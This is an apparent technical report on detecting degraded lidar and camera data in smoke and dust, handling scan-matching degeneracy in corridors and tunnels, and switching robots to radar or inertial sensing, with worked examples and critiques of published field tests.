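N is the number of points in the patch, m is their average distance, and the upper sum runs over all pairs of points, with distances r₁ and r₂. Each pair's weight w is larger when the points are closer together, and W is the sum of the weights. Suppose four neighbouring beams measure 10, 10, 20 and 20 metres, as they would for two solid objects. If adjacent pairs have weight 1 and all others 0, I is 0.33. If the beams measure 10, 20, 10 and 20 metres, as they might among drifting particles, I is −1, although the average and variance are the same.

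The choice of weights is crucial. The 2023 paper also allows equal weights for all pairs, but then *I* equals −1/(N − 1) whatever the distances are, so the score depends only on the number of points.

A dense cloud with a smooth front would score much like a wall. Heavy rain caused a similar problem on the road, where some lidars produced compact clusters of false points. The score therefore includes a multiplier that grows as the patch's average intensity (the strength of its echoes) falls below normal. The multiplier is never less than 1, so it moves I further from zero, whether I is positive or negative. A compact false cluster has a positive I, so it gets an unusually high score, and a monitor that flags only low scores would miss it.

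The developers tested the score on more than 10,000 miles of truck data from two very different lidars. They left unusually high intensity out of the formula, even though one lidar with a broken internal part had produced it, because road signs also raise the average intensity. They accepted losing one clue to a rare hardware fault to avoid a false alarm every time a truck passed a sign.

Low intensity is a useful clue because airborne particles usually return little light, but its scale varies by instrument and place. In an example from *Autoware in Construction* (2026), a paper on lidar at building sites, selecting points with an intensity of 1 or lower picks out the dust behind a vehicle. Another lidar would need a different limit. The paper also explains that dust can return the strongest echo of a pulse and still have a low reported intensity, because some lidars correct intensity for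 distance. Kyuroson and colleagues recalculate their limit from the incoming data. It came to about 1.9, 5.3 and 4.6 in their three experiments, so keeping the first limit would probably have let through much of the smoke in the second.

Bad weather can change a lidar measurement in an unexpected direction. *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* reports a short, intense rainstorm in which the reflectivity of a lidar target fell while the number of points on it rose. Low-level scattering from the target's surface may explain the extra points. A monitor that used a falling point count as its sign of degradation would have rated the data as better during the storm.

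### Contrast and transmission in camera images

A camera monitor can measure how much of the available brightness range an image uses. Peynot, Underwood and Scheding (2009), in *Towards Reliable Perception for Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Challenging Conditions*, used Shannon entropy:

H = Σ P(x) log₂(1/P(x))

P(x) is the fraction of pixels with brightness x. An image that uses all 256 levels equally has an entropy of 8 bits, one that is half black and half white has 1 bit, and a uniform grey frame has 0.

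Researchers parked a vehicle beside a dirt road and drove a car past it at speeds from about 10 to 90 kilometres an hour. Image entropy rose each time the car came into view, then fell below its normal level as dust covered the image. It fell further when the car was going faster. In a separate test with smoke, the entropy of colour images fell but that of thermal images did not.

This test was easy with the stationary camera because the normal entropy level stayed constant. A moving robot has no constant normal level, because entropy is also low in an image of a blank wall in clean air or a correctly exposed image of a dark room.

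*FIRE-LIVWO*, the coal-mine study, instead estimates the fraction of light that gets through the air, which is t in Koschmieder's law, I = Jt + B(1 − t). If a pixel shows a black object, J is 0 and t = 1 − I/B. The method assumes that nearly every small patch of a clear image contains a pixel that is almost black in at least one colour (the dark channel prior). In the earlier example, the camera recorded a brightness of 175 for a black door 5 metres away in smoke of brightness 200, which gives t = 0.125, close to the true value of 0.14.

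The monitor averages t over the image, and when the average is 0.4 or less, the robot relies less on its camera and more on its radar. The mine robot drove through the smoke at 0.3 metres a second and recorded these scores:

| Position | Air | Average t |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | Clear | 0.88 |
| 10 m | Edge of the smoke | 0.66 |
| 25 m | Densest smoke | 0.02 |
| 35 m | Thinning smoke | 0.40 |
| 53 m | Clear | 0.66 |

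*FIRE-LIVWO* reports an alarm at 10 metres, but the score there was 0.66, well above the threshold, so the alarm must have come later. The score was the same at the edge of the smoke as in the clear air at 53 metres. A threshold of 0.7 would have detected the edge of the smoke but also raised a false alarm in clear air, while a threshold of 0.4 avoids the false alarm but misses the light smoke.

The score also depends on the scene, because t falls with distance. In smoke with a visibility of 10 metres, a wall 2 metres away gives t = 0.46, which passes, and a wall 5 metres away gives 0.14, which fails. The near wall really is visible, so this is reasonable for a camera, but the robot could lose its view just by turning around. White surfaces can fail the test even in clear air, because a patch with no dark pixel resembles smoke. The method therefore suits a coal mine unusually well, but not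 a white-tiled stairwell.

The mine tests don't isolate the detector's contribution. Two methods without it failed in the smoke, but they had no radar either.

### Disagreement between sensors

A comparison between two sensors depends much less on what a normal scene looks like. Peynot and colleagues mounted a laser scanner and a radar close together on an eight-wheeled vehicle. For every direction, they computed the squared difference between the two distances:

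e = (laser distance − radar distance)²

In clear air, the laser and radar measure nearly the same distance. In dust, the laser measures the distance to the cloud, while the radar measures the distance to the ground or wall behind it. The team stirred up dust by driving with sharp turns and collected about 55,000 pairs of distances. They used 2,000 pairs to fit two bell curves to e, the squared difference between the distances. The clear-air curve had an average of 0.2 square metres, and the dust curve had an average of about 40 and a very wide spread. Clear air and dust are equally likely at e = 1.19 square metres, a difference of 1.09 metres. When the team removed every laser point above that limit, all the dust disappeared from the map, while the ground, a parked car and most of the walls and fences remained.

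The calculation assumes that half the points are dust. If 5% were dust instead, the limit would rise only from 1.09 to 1.19 metres, because the clear-air differences are tightly grouped.

Dust less than about a metre in front of a wall would still pass through the filter. The filter also removed some real wall points, because the laser and the radar sat in slightly different places and a nearby vertical wall exaggerated the difference between their views.

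When two sensors disagree, the disagreement does not show which one is faulty, so Peynot and colleagues suggested adding a third. In smoke, there is good physical reason to suspect the lidar, but a radar ghost can produce the same pattern. If the lidar correctly reports a wall at 4 metres and the radar reports a reflection at 5.6 metres, the readings look just like those from smoke in front of a wall at 5.6 metres. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the same ambiguity for cameras and radar, and suggests resolving it by comparing each sensor's reading with a prediction from its own recent data.

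Agreement between sensors can also mislead, since two identical lidars would both measure the leading edge of a dust cloud and so agree on the wrong distance. Possenti and colleagues point out that people who combine sensors often assume that the sensors fail independently, and that software and calibration faults can break this assumption. A lidar knocked slightly out of alignment, for instance, may appear normal on every statistic in this section so far, and only a comparison with another sensor would reveal the offset.

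### A model of healthy data

Recordings of sensors failing in smoke are scarce, and no collection covers every kind of failure, but normal data are plentiful. One-class detection therefore trains a model only on normal data and treats any data the model fits poorly as suspect.

The survey *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes a related method that Zhang and colleagues used to measure how rain degrades lidar. Their network converts each scan into a point in an abstract space, and the scan's degradation score is the point's distance from a learned centre. In simulated rain, the rank correlation between the score and the rainfall reached 0.82, where 1 would mean that ranking the scans by score and by rainfall gave the same order.

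Mukherjee and colleagues built their monitor around the way scans change over time. Their procedure had six steps.

1. The software reduces each scan to twelve numbers. Six describe its points: how many there are, how many 3-metre cubes of space contain at least one, and the mean, median, standard deviation and interquartile range (the spread of the middle half) of the density in those cubes. Two more are the median and interquartile range of the intensity. The others are the age of the scan, the distance between the positions that lidar and radar odometry report, the shift in the centre of the point cloud since the last scan, and the robot's speed of rotation.
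2. It rescales each number by its average and spread in healthy data, so that a count in the thousands doesn't swamp a shift of a few centimetres.
3. It collects the last 100 scans into a window of 1,200 numbers, leaving out any repeated scans.
4. An LSTM autoencoder tries to reproduce the window. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it from the compressed version. An LSTM (long short-term memory) network processes a sequence in order and carries information forward from earlier steps. The team trained theirs on one clear-air drive around a P-shaped tunnel route, so it should rebuild healthy sequences well and unfamiliar ones badly.
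5. The monitor computes the average squared difference between the window and its reconstruction, and then averages the last 50 of these errors. It raises an alarm if the result exceeds the 99th percentile of the errors on the healthy training windows.
6. Separately, the monitor applies the 1.5-second age rule, because the network produces no new error when no new scan arrives. Either alarm switches the robot from lidar odometry to radar odometry.

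At 5 scans a second, the 100-scan window takes 20 seconds to fill, so there is no learned score for the first 20 seconds of a drive. The averaging adds almost 10 seconds, which means each decision uses about 30 seconds of data.

The alarm comes sooner when the new scans are worse. These estimates assume that smoke arrives suddenly, that healthy scans add nothing to the error, and that every smoky scan adds the same amount. If a window full of smoky scans has an error 100 times the threshold, the alarm comes after about 10 scans, or 2 seconds. At four times the threshold, it takes about 50 scans, or 10 seconds. In mild smoke, where the error barely exceeds the threshold, it takes nearly 30 seconds. A robot moving at 1.2 metres a second covers 12 metres in 10 seconds, and at the Erzberg four panels vanished from the lidar data within 19 seconds.

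### What happened in the tunnel

On the P-shaped route in dense smoke, the learned score switched the robot to radar 78 seconds into the recording, 52 seconds before the lidar data went stale and met the age rule. Lidar odometry alone diverged, and its typical distance from the combined estimate reached about 18 kilometres. Over the whole drive, the radar estimate was typically about 1.1 metres from the combined estimate.

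That last figure is less impressive than it looks. After a switch to radar, the combined estimate is the radar's position, so the two can differ only while the robot is using lidar. There was no independent ground truth, and the radar estimate served as the reference in smoke, so any drift in it would go undetected.

There was also no independent record of when the lidar data first went bad. The switch at 78 seconds could have been prompt, long after the first corrupted scan, or a false alarm raised before smoke corrupted the data. Still, the learned score took the robot off lidar well before the data stopped, which the age rule alone could not have done.

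Mukherjee and colleagues also drove through a round tunnel. They credit the age rule with the switch there, but report the switch at about 35 seconds and stale data at about 90. If those times are right, the learned score must have acted before the age rule in this tunnel too.

To find out which features mattered, the team removed them group by group, retrained the network and replayed the P-shaped smoke drive. In the last version, they kept the original network and switched off only the separate age rule.

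| Version | First switch to radar | Time before data went stale |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve features | 78.0 s | 52.0 s |
| Without the six point-count and density features | 125.0 s | 5.0 s |
| Without the lidar–radar disagreement | 78.3 s | 51.7 s |
| Without the centre shift and rotation | 74.4 s | 55.6 s |
| Without intensity | 80.1 s | 49.9 s |
| Without the separate age rule | 76.7 s | 53.3 s |

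The point-count and density features mattered most. Without them, the switch came 47 seconds later, at almost the same time as the loss of data. Disagreement between lidar and radar, which was very effective against dust in Peynot's test, made almost no difference here. One reason may be that it was measured as the difference between two estimated positions, which takes time to build up, while Peynot compared individual distances.

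Differences of a second or two in this table probably mean little. The age rule can only add alarms, so removing it cannot make the first switch earlier. But the switch came 1.3 seconds earlier without it, so something else must have varied between the runs. The 3.6-second gain from removing the centre shift and rotation might be real, but one drive is not enough to tell.

### Setting the threshold

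A threshold at the 99th percentile of errors on healthy training windows sets a nominal false alarm rate of 1%. At five windows a second, that would be one false alarm every 20 seconds on average, so the monitor averages 50 errors before it decides. The averaging removes isolated spikes but delays detection.

The nominal rate also comes from the drive used to train the network, and networks usually reproduce their training data better than new data. *RESCUE* (2026), which evaluates monitors for simulated robot arms, uses the false alarm rate measured on runs kept out of a monitor's training. Those runs still involved familiar tasks, so the rates may not hold for new ones. The tunnel monitor has passed one test on new data, a clear-air run through the round tunnel, which the network had not trained on, without an unnecessary switch.

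The share of a monitor's alarms that are correct depends on how common faults are. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) describes a camera monitor for a robot arm that reaches for door handles. Its developers chose the alarm threshold using 692 labelled images, 20% of which showed something wrong. At the best threshold, 73.8% of the flagged images were abnormal, and the monitor caught 82.3% of the abnormal ones. That is about 114 faults caught, 24 missed and 40 false alarms among 554 good images, a false alarm rate of roughly 7%.

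If only 1% of the images were abnormal, the same monitor would flag about 82 real faults and more than 700 good images in every 10,000, so only one flag in ten would be correct. At 15 images a second, it would raise about one false alarm every second. The developers measured its error rates on the images they had used to choose the threshold, which tends to make a monitor look more accurate than it is.

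Requiring several flags in a row would remove many of the false alarms but also hide brief faults, such as the collision with a door handle that this monitor missed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists excessive alerts, stale information and wrong thresholds among the ways monitors themselves fail.

### When a new place looks like a fault

Most of the twelve numbers can change when a robot moves from a narrow tunnel into a large hall, even if nothing is faulty. The points spread over more 3-metre cubes, each cube holds fewer of them, and the distant walls may return weaker echoes. A model trained only on healthy tunnels cannot distinguish a scan that is unusual because of smoke from one that is unusual because the place is new. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that the layout, the surfaces and the robot's own motion can all look like degradation, and they leave tests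 in other environments to future work.

Training on more healthy data from more kinds of places would reduce these false alarms, but it would also widen the range that the model classifies as normal. If the data covered tunnels, halls and stairwells, that range would include a much greater spread of densities, and thin smoke might fall within it. Contaminated training data would have the same effect, because a model trained on a "healthy" drive with a little dust in the air would learn to classify dust as normal.

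Comparing lidar and radar distances could help tell a new hall from a smoky tunnel when their statistics look alike. In the hall, both sensors should measure distant walls, whereas smoke shortens the lidar's distances but not the radar's. However, the small radars on the tunnel robot reach only 8 to 10 metres, so in a large hall they might detect no wall to compare.

*PATCH* (2026), which also monitors robot arms, tests for this problem. It counts false alarms separately for undisturbed runs, irrelevant changes to the scene and brief obstructions. A similar test for a smoke monitor could be a drive through an unfamiliar building in clean air, where a monitor that only detects change would raise false alarms.

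How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what the robot does in response. On the P-shaped route in clear air, radar and lidar odometry gave positions only 6.5 centimetres apart, so an unnecessary switch to radar would have done almost no harm there. An unnecessary stop in a stairwell could hold up a fire crew. The same score could therefore trigger two responses, with a low threshold for changing sensors and a higher one for stopping. However, the tunnel monitor uses up to 30 seconds of data for each decision, so it would be too slow to trigger emergency braking at any threshold.

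## Detecting when a position estimate is no longer constrained

A robot can lose track of its position even when every distance its lidar measures is accurate. In a long, smooth corridor whose end is out of view, a scan from one spot is almost identical to a scan from 5 metres further on, so the data fit both positions equally well. This is called degeneracy, meaning that the measurements don't determine the robot's position in at least one direction. A monitor that checks raw data would pass these scans because nothing is wrong with them, so software has to detect degeneracy by examining the calculation that turns a scan into a position.

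### How scan matching finds a position

Most lidar odometry relies on a procedure called iterative closest point, or ICP. The software starts with a guess of the robot's new position, often from wheel or leg odometry, and lays the new scan over the map at that position. It pairs each scan point with the nearest map point and uses the surrounding map points to work out which way the surface faces there. The result is the surface's normal, an arrow of length 1 at right angles to the surface. For each pair, the mismatch is

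r = n · (Rp + t − q)

where p is the scan point, q is the map point, n is the normal at q, and R and t are the rotation and shift that would correct the guess. The dot product keeps only the part of the gap that is perpendicular to the surface, so r is the distance from the point to the plane of the surface. The software chooses R and t to minimise the sum of all the r², moves the scan, pairs the points again and repeats until the scan stops moving.

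Lidar beams rarely hit the same spot on a wall twice, so measuring each scan point's distance to the wall's plane suits lidar, because that distance doesn't change when the point slides along the wall. For the same reason, a wall gives no information about movement parallel to it.

The Hessian of the sum is a matrix describing how fast the sum grows as the scan moves away from its best fit. Its eigenvectors are a set of perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue λ. Moving the scan a distance d in one of these directions adds λd² to the sum. The larger the eigenvalue, the more tightly the data constrain the position in that direction, and if it is zero, they don't constrain it at all.

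### A corridor in two dimensions

Suppose a robot in a corridor already knows which way it is facing, and its lidar records 200 points on the side walls and 4 on the end wall. Only the side-wall points resist a shift y across the corridor, and only the end-wall points resist a shift x along it. A shift therefore adds

200y² + 4x²

to the sum, and the eigenvalues are 200 and 4.

They also determine how precise the position is. If each distance has an independent random error with a standard deviation σ of 1 centimetre, the position's standard deviation is σ/√λ, or 0.7 millimetres across the corridor and 5 millimetres along it. Four points on the end wall are enough if the software pairs them correctly.

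When smoke hides the end wall, the second eigenvalue drops from 4 to 0. Every position along the corridor then fits the remaining 200 measurements equally well, although they are as accurate as before and still determine the robot's distance from the side walls to within a millimetre.

The matrix for a real robot has six eigenvalues, because the robot can shift in three directions and turn about three axes. On open, flat ground, a scan can slide in any horizontal direction or turn about the vertical axis without fitting noticeably worse, so three of the six are close to zero (Hulchuk, Bayer and Faigl 2026, *LiLi*).

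Eigenvalues in unconstrained directions are never exactly zero, because the software estimates the normals from noisy points. Suppose the side-wall normals in the corridor are off by 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees). Each side-wall point appears to contribute 0.05² = 0.0025 to the eigenvalue along the corridor, and 200 of them add up to 0.5. A lidar with 2,000 side-wall points would produce a false eigenvalue of 5, which is more than the real end wall provided. Hatleskog and Alexis (2024), in *Probabilistic Degeneracy Detection for Point-to-Plane Error Minimization*, show that the computed movement in such a direction is entirely noise.

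### Updating only the constrained directions

The standard remedy comes from *On Degeneracy of Optimization-based State Estimation Problems* (Zhang, Kaess and Singh, 2016). They imagined adding one extra measurement that agrees with the solution, then shifting it a small distance to see how far the solution moves. The degeneracy factor is the size of the shift divided by the largest movement it can cause, and they proved that this factor equals the smallest eigenvalue plus 1. In the corridor, shifting the measurement 10 centimetres sideways moves the estimate 0.5 millimetres. Shifting it 10 centimetres along the corridor moves the estimate 2 centimetres while the end wall is visible, and the full 10 centimetres once smoke hides the wall.

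Their method has three steps:

1. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the Hessian.
2. Mark every direction whose eigenvalue is below a threshold as degenerate.
3. Use the scan match in the other directions, and keep the prediction from another source in the degenerate ones.

The prediction can come from a camera, from the wheels or from the assumption that the robot keeps moving at the same speed. In the smoky corridor, the lidar would still determine the distance to the side walls, while the wheels would provide the distance travelled.

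Zhang and colleagues tested this on a 538-metre walk through and around a building, with a person carrying a camera and a lidar. The route had two places that were degenerate for the camera and two for the lidar. The estimated path ended about 3.8 metres from the true position, or 0.71% of the distance walked. Without the method, the path contained sudden jumps. When they instead added a weak motion assumption in every direction, the final error was about three times as large, because the assumption also disturbed the estimate in directions that the sensors had measured well.

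Later systems also treat each direction separately. *Resilient Odometry via Hierarchical Adaptation* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives lidar a confidence for each direction, which is lower along a corridor than across it. *FIRE-LIVWO* uses the Hessian's eigenvalues to decide when its mine robot should add wheel odometry.

### Why a threshold fails at the next site

Zhang and colleagues took one recording with both good and degenerate scenes and set their threshold halfway between the smallest eigenvalues of the two groups. But an eigenvalue is a sum over points, so it grows with the number of points. For rotation, it also grows with the square of the points' distance, so a point 10 metres away can count 100 times as much as one a metre away. The eigenvalue also depends on the lidar's noise and the weights in the software.

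Hatleskog and Alexis applied the 2016 test at four sites and had to choose a different threshold at each.

| Site | Lidar | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Construction site | 16 beams, half its field of view | 24 |
| Mine | 16 beams, full field of view | 48, or 150 after tuning on the recording |
| Cylindrical tank | 64 beams, half its field of view | 0 |
| Bicycle tunnel | 128 beams, full field of view | 123 |

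They got a threshold of 48 for the mine by doubling the construction-site value, because the field of view had also doubled. The result was only about a third of the value that worked well, though the rule is sensible. In the tank, the smallest eigenvalues in good and degenerate stretches overlapped so much that no threshold helped, and a threshold of 0 switches the test off.

Tuna, Nubert and colleagues (2022) had the same difficulty in *X-ICP*. A threshold of 120 suited most of their sites, but they raised it to 200 in a city park. In the mine, the threshold of 120 detected the degenerate tunnel with a 16-beam lidar but missed it with a 128-beam one, because the extra points raised the eigenvalues. The robot still got through the tunnel without much drift, so a missed detection does not always cause a failure.

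### Counting the points that matter

X-ICP replaces the eigenvalues with a sum of scores, one for each point. The score measures how closely the surface normal at that point lines up with the direction being tested, from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (parallel). X-ICP leaves out scores below 0.17 as probable noise. This removes the false information in the corridor example, because each side-wall point scores only 0.05 and is left out, however many there are.

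The software uses the total to put each direction in one of three categories. If the data constrain the direction well, the scan match proceeds as usual. If they don't constrain it at all, the software keeps the prediction. If they constrain it partly, the software computes the movement in that direction from only the best-aligned points, which uses a few good measurements that a yes-or-no test would discard.

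A legged robot carried the 16-beam lidar 522 metres through an abandoned Swiss mine and back. X-ICP's estimate ended 0.27 metres from the true position, against 6.37 metres for the 2016 test. *Degeneracy-aware factors with applications to underwater SLAM* (Hinduja, Ho and Kaess, 2019) describes a method that updates its threshold at each iteration, and that method's estimate ended 24.17 metres away. It marked too many directions as degenerate, so it relied on leg odometry while the robot's feet were slipping on rocks and rails.

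The end position makes X-ICP look more accurate than it was over the whole route, probably because errors on the way in can cancel on the way out. Its average error over the route was 2.05 metres, compared with 3.36 metres for the 2016 test. The in-between category still seems to help. A simplified version without it, which also checked for degeneracy only once per scan, ended 5.34 metres off.

Tuna and colleagues used the same three limits at every site, but they had to discard more low values for the noisier 128-beam lidar. The group also changed the limits for a later study with different mapping software. The count therefore transfers between sites better than eigenvalues do, but it may need retuning for a different robot.

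### Comparing information with noise

Hatleskog and Alexis estimate how much of each eigenvalue is noise. They start with the distance error in the lidar's datasheet, 1 to 1.5 centimetres for the lidars they used, and calculate how much false information such errors would add in each direction. They then calculate the probability that the real information is at least ten times the false information, and multiply the position update in that direction by this probability, so the update can shrink gradually instead of dropping straight to zero.

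In the corridor with the end wall visible, the real information along the corridor is 4. If the normals are accurate to 0.02 radians (about 1 degree), the false information is 0.08. The real information is 50 times as large, so the update is almost unchanged. If the normals are accurate to 0.05 radians, the false information is 0.5, the ratio falls to 8, and the method makes little use of the end wall. With a fixed threshold between 0.5 and 4, the method would have used the end wall in both cases.

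In the mine, the noise-aware method's average position error was 0.04 metres, against 0.57 metres for the 2016 test with the scaled threshold and 0.18 metres for Hinduja's method. In the 500-metre bicycle tunnel, the 2016 test underestimated the length by about 110 metres, even though its threshold had been tuned on that recording and the drone's radar was measuring the drone's speed. The noise-aware method got the length right with the settings from the tank. Only the mine had a reference path, so results at the other sites were judged by whether walls appeared twice in the map.

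In the X-ICP tests, Hinduja's method had an average error of 5.79 metres in the same mine. The difference is probably due to the fallback prediction, which came from a camera in one study and from the motion of slipping legs in the other. The quality of that prediction can therefore matter more than the choice of detector.

The eigenvalue and noise-aware calculations both keep the pairs of points fixed, but when a scan slides along a wall, its points are paired with different ones. LiLi, the 2026 method by Hulchuk and colleagues, accounts for this by pushing the matched scan a short distance, running the matching again with new pairs, and checking whether the scan returns. If it stays displaced, the direction of the displacement is degenerate.

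LiLi and the 2016 test were compared on five computer-generated shapes by sliding each scan in the directions the method had identified as unconstrained and measuring how far it strayed from the surface. On a flat plane without noise, the scan strayed by 0.033 units with both methods. With noise, it strayed by 0.057 units with LiLi and 0.251 with the 2016 test. In a real 260-metre tunnel, a wheeled robot had an error of 0.29 metres on a one-way trip using LiLi, against 0.37 metres using the 2016 test. On a 430-metre round trip, the error with LiLi was 0.54 metres, while the 2016 test failed completely.

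The failure began at the cluttered tunnel entrance, where the test missed the degeneracy and the software added scans to the map in the wrong places. The corrupted map then looked cluttered everywhere, so the test could not detect degeneracy later. This evidence comes from only two runs and includes no comparison with the noise-aware method. Hulchuk and colleagues also warn that LiLi may falsely report degeneracy in highly repetitive places.

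### What to do with a degenerate direction

In *Informed, Constrained, Aligned* (2024), Tuna, Nubert and colleagues compared ways of responding to degeneracy. They gave every method that needed a degeneracy detector the same one, a simplified X-ICP, and tested the methods in simulation, in an open field near a forest, on a construction site and in a bicycle tunnel. More than 80% of the tunnel recording was degenerate, and the only recognisable features along the tunnel's length were the sunken housings of its lights.

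They found that without a reliable outside estimate, the software has to act on the degeneracy inside the matching calculation. Discarding badly fitting points doesn't solve the problem, because it can't supply missing information. Soft constraints, which penalise movement in a degenerate direction without forbidding it, did better in some complicated scenes. But the team had to tune the constraints' strength by hand, and did so in the bicycle tunnel, which was also a test site.

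It is also hard to tell how much degeneracy handling improves a whole system's accuracy. On a 418-metre corridor loop in *FUSE* (2026), a system that weakens corrections in poorly constrained directions ended 1.63 metres off, while FAST-LIO2 ended 8.19 metres off. Faster-LIO, a close relative of FAST-LIO2 designed mainly for speed, ended 1.77 metres off, so most of the improvement may have come from something else.

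### When a wrong position looks certain

Estimators usually report a covariance, a matrix that describes how uncertain the position is. In scan matching, the simplest version is σ² times the inverse of the Hessian, which gives the σ/√λ of the corridor example. This formula assumes that the errors are independent and that every point lies on the surface it was paired with. With 10,000 points and an error of 1 centimetre each, it gives a precision of 0.1 millimetres, but if all the points share a 1-centimetre calibration error, the position is still a centimetre off.

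Smoke breaks the second assumption. Suppose the robot in the corridor moves 20 centimetres between two scans, and the lidar records 500 points on smoke about 3 metres ahead. If the smoke is fairly even, these points stay 3 metres ahead as the robot advances, like a wall that moves with it. The 4 end-wall points fit a movement of 20 centimetres and the 500 smoke points fit no movement, so the best fit is

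(4 × 20 + 500 × 0) / 504 = 0.16 cm

The eigenvalue along the corridor has risen from 4 to 504, so the reported standard deviation has fallen from 5 millimetres to 0.45. The actual error is more than 400 times the reported standard deviation. Some software recalculates σ from the remaining mismatch, but here that would raise the standard deviation only to about 0.8 millimetres. Discarding badly fitting points would make things worse, because the four points on the real wall fit worst.

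None of the field tests above took place in smoke, but the designs of the methods suggest that all of them would accept this result. Zhang and colleagues proved that their degeneracy factor depends on which way the measured surfaces face, not on where they are. The factor also doesn't account for whether the surfaces are solid. X-ICP would count 500 well-aligned points, twice the number required to treat the direction as fully constrained. The noise-aware test uses datasheet errors, which describe measurements of solid objects. With LiLi, the scan would return to the false wall after each push.

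The map can also come to match a wrong position. *SA-LIVO* (2026) describes how, in a common type of map, the software keeps updating the planes with new points that it has placed using a drifting estimate. The mismatch between later scans and these planes then stays small despite the drift.

An independent measurement would expose the error, since the wheels would show 20 centimetres of movement and the lidar less than 2 millimetres. Filtering out the smoke points before matching would also help. If the smoke hid the end wall and the filter removed all 500 smoke points, the eigenvalue would drop to about zero and any of these tests could detect the degeneracy. But if the filter missed 50 of them, X-ICP would calculate the robot's movement along the corridor from the smoke alone, because it requires only 35 well-aligned points to treat a direction as partly constrained.

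## Switching to radar, thermal cameras and inertial sensors

In the smoky corridor of the last section, lidar odometry put the robot's movement at 0.16 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 0.45 millimetres, when the robot had really moved 20 centimetres. Suppose the robot also has a radar, which puts the movement at 20 centimetres with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. Fusion software usually weights each measurement by 1/σ², so that precise measurements count for more:

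x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

With lengths in centimetres, the lidar's weight is 494 and the radar's is 0.25, so the combined estimate is 0.17 centimetres. The radar's measurement was correct but barely changed the estimate. Corrupted data distort a joint estimate in this way whenever they come with a small σ, because the formula assumes that every σ is correct.

Once a monitor has flagged the lidar, the software can lower the lidar's weight, ignore it in some directions, or switch to the radar. Lowering the weight helps only if the cut is drastic. At a tenth of the original weight, the estimate is 0.26 centimetres. Reducing the lidar's share of the estimate to 10% requires dividing its weight by nearly 18,000, and the estimate is then 18 centimetres, still 10% short. Ignoring the lidar only along the corridor, as software does after a Hessian test, gives the full 20 centimetres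 and keeps the precise distance to the side walls. Switching to the radar also gives 20 centimetres but loses that precision.

None of these responses corrects the errors that bad data caused before the alarm. In *AF-RLIO*, as in many systems, one filter estimates the robot's position and velocity together with the inertial sensor's zero-point errors. If smoky scans show no movement while the inertial sensor registers an acceleration, the filter may wrongly treat the acceleration as a zero-point error and adjust for it. The robot then starts its fallback with a miscalibrated inertial sensor, and often with smoke in its map.

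### Replacing lidar with radar

AF-RLIO checks each lidar scan for points that belong to distinct shapes. If these stay below 1% of all points, it switches entirely from lidar to radar until the scans recover. Radar points are too sparse to match reliably against a lidar map, so the software prepares a separate radar map before it switches, and a fresh lidar map before it switches back. The inertial sensor runs throughout.

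The smoke test described at the start of the report compared AF-RLIO with FAST-LIO2, which has no radar, and with two AF-RLIO variants, one with its lidar disabled and one that always used lidar and radar together. The table gives their position errors in metres, along with results from four drives in public datasets.

| Drive | Lidar (FAST-LIO2) | Radar | Both, always | Switching (AF-RLIO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
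| Outdoor smoke | 12.8 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Snow | 2.81 | 10.95 | 11.46 | 2.76 |
| Many moving obstacles | 1.31 | 2.64 | 3.70 | 1.04 |
| City with a tunnel | 21.67 | 9.10 | 5.05 | 2.59 |
| Highway with a tunnel | 203.3 | 216.7 | 168.0 | 24.9 |

In smoke, all three systems with radar did well, and the differences of 8 to 12 centimetres between them come from a single run. The other drives are better evidence for switching between sensors. In snow and among moving obstacles, the system that always used both sensors did worse than either lidar or radar alone. The radar's coarse data made a good lidar estimate worse, so combining sensors can do harm even without smoke. The snow drive also shows why a robot should switch sensors based on the data, not the weather. Lidar still worked in that snow, and a robot that had changed to radar would have had about four times the error.

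A hard switch works less well for satellite positions. The AF-RLIO paper tests three ways of using GPS on a drive through a tunnel, where the signal disappears and then returns. In the gradual method, the software compares the GPS data with the robot's own estimates of its movement and speed, then adds up the squared differences, each divided by its expected variance. It uses GPS fully when the total is small, ignores it when the total is large, and changes its weight gradually in between. The position error was 2.26 metres with this method and 22.82 metres with a single yes-or-no threshold, and the system failed without any check.

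The gradual method probably worked better because odometry drifts in a tunnel. At the exit, correct GPS positions disagree with the drifted estimate, and accepting them at full weight makes the estimate jump. Lidar and radar odometry both measure movement from the last known position, so switching between them doesn't cause this jump. This may be why a hard switch was good enough in *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, the other tunnel study that used one.

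Any hard threshold can also make a robot switch back and forth between sensors when the data fluctuate around it. Engineers prevent this by requiring the fault to persist for a while, which delays the switch.

The mine robot in *FIRE-LIVWO* makes a smaller change when its camera images show smoke. Its software reduces the camera's influence and adds the radar's velocity measurements, but keeps the lidar in the estimate. This is reasonable in light smoke, but the arithmetic at the start of this section applies when smoke is dense enough to create a false wall of lidar points.

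### Super Odometry's four levels

Super Odometry, the system Zhao and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon, uses all of these responses. It starts with adjustments that take little computation and moves to more drastic ones as the data get worse.

1. The software selects reliable features. For each point that it tracks in the camera image, it estimates how precisely it can find the point again in the next frame, and it gives the vague ones less weight. For lidar, it examines how the neighbours of each point spread out in three perpendicular directions, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃. Flatness is (σ₂ − σ₃)/(σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃), which is 0.5 for a patch of wall with spreads of 10, 10 and 0, and zero for a puff of smoke that spreads equally in all directions.
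2. It weights each direction separately. Every matched lidar point gets a label for the direction of movement or rotation that it constrains most. The confidence in a direction is 6 times its share of the labels, so 600 points spread evenly over the six directions give a confidence of 1 in each. If only 10 of the 600 constrain forward movement, the confidence there is 0.1, and the camera or the inertial sensor supplies most of the forward estimate.
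3. It disables a whole sensor if the sensor's contribution stays below 10% for more than 2 to 4 seconds. This saves computing time as well as keeping out bad data. The team found both values by trial and treats them as adjustable.
4. If camera and lidar both fail, a neural network estimates the movement from the inertial sensor alone.

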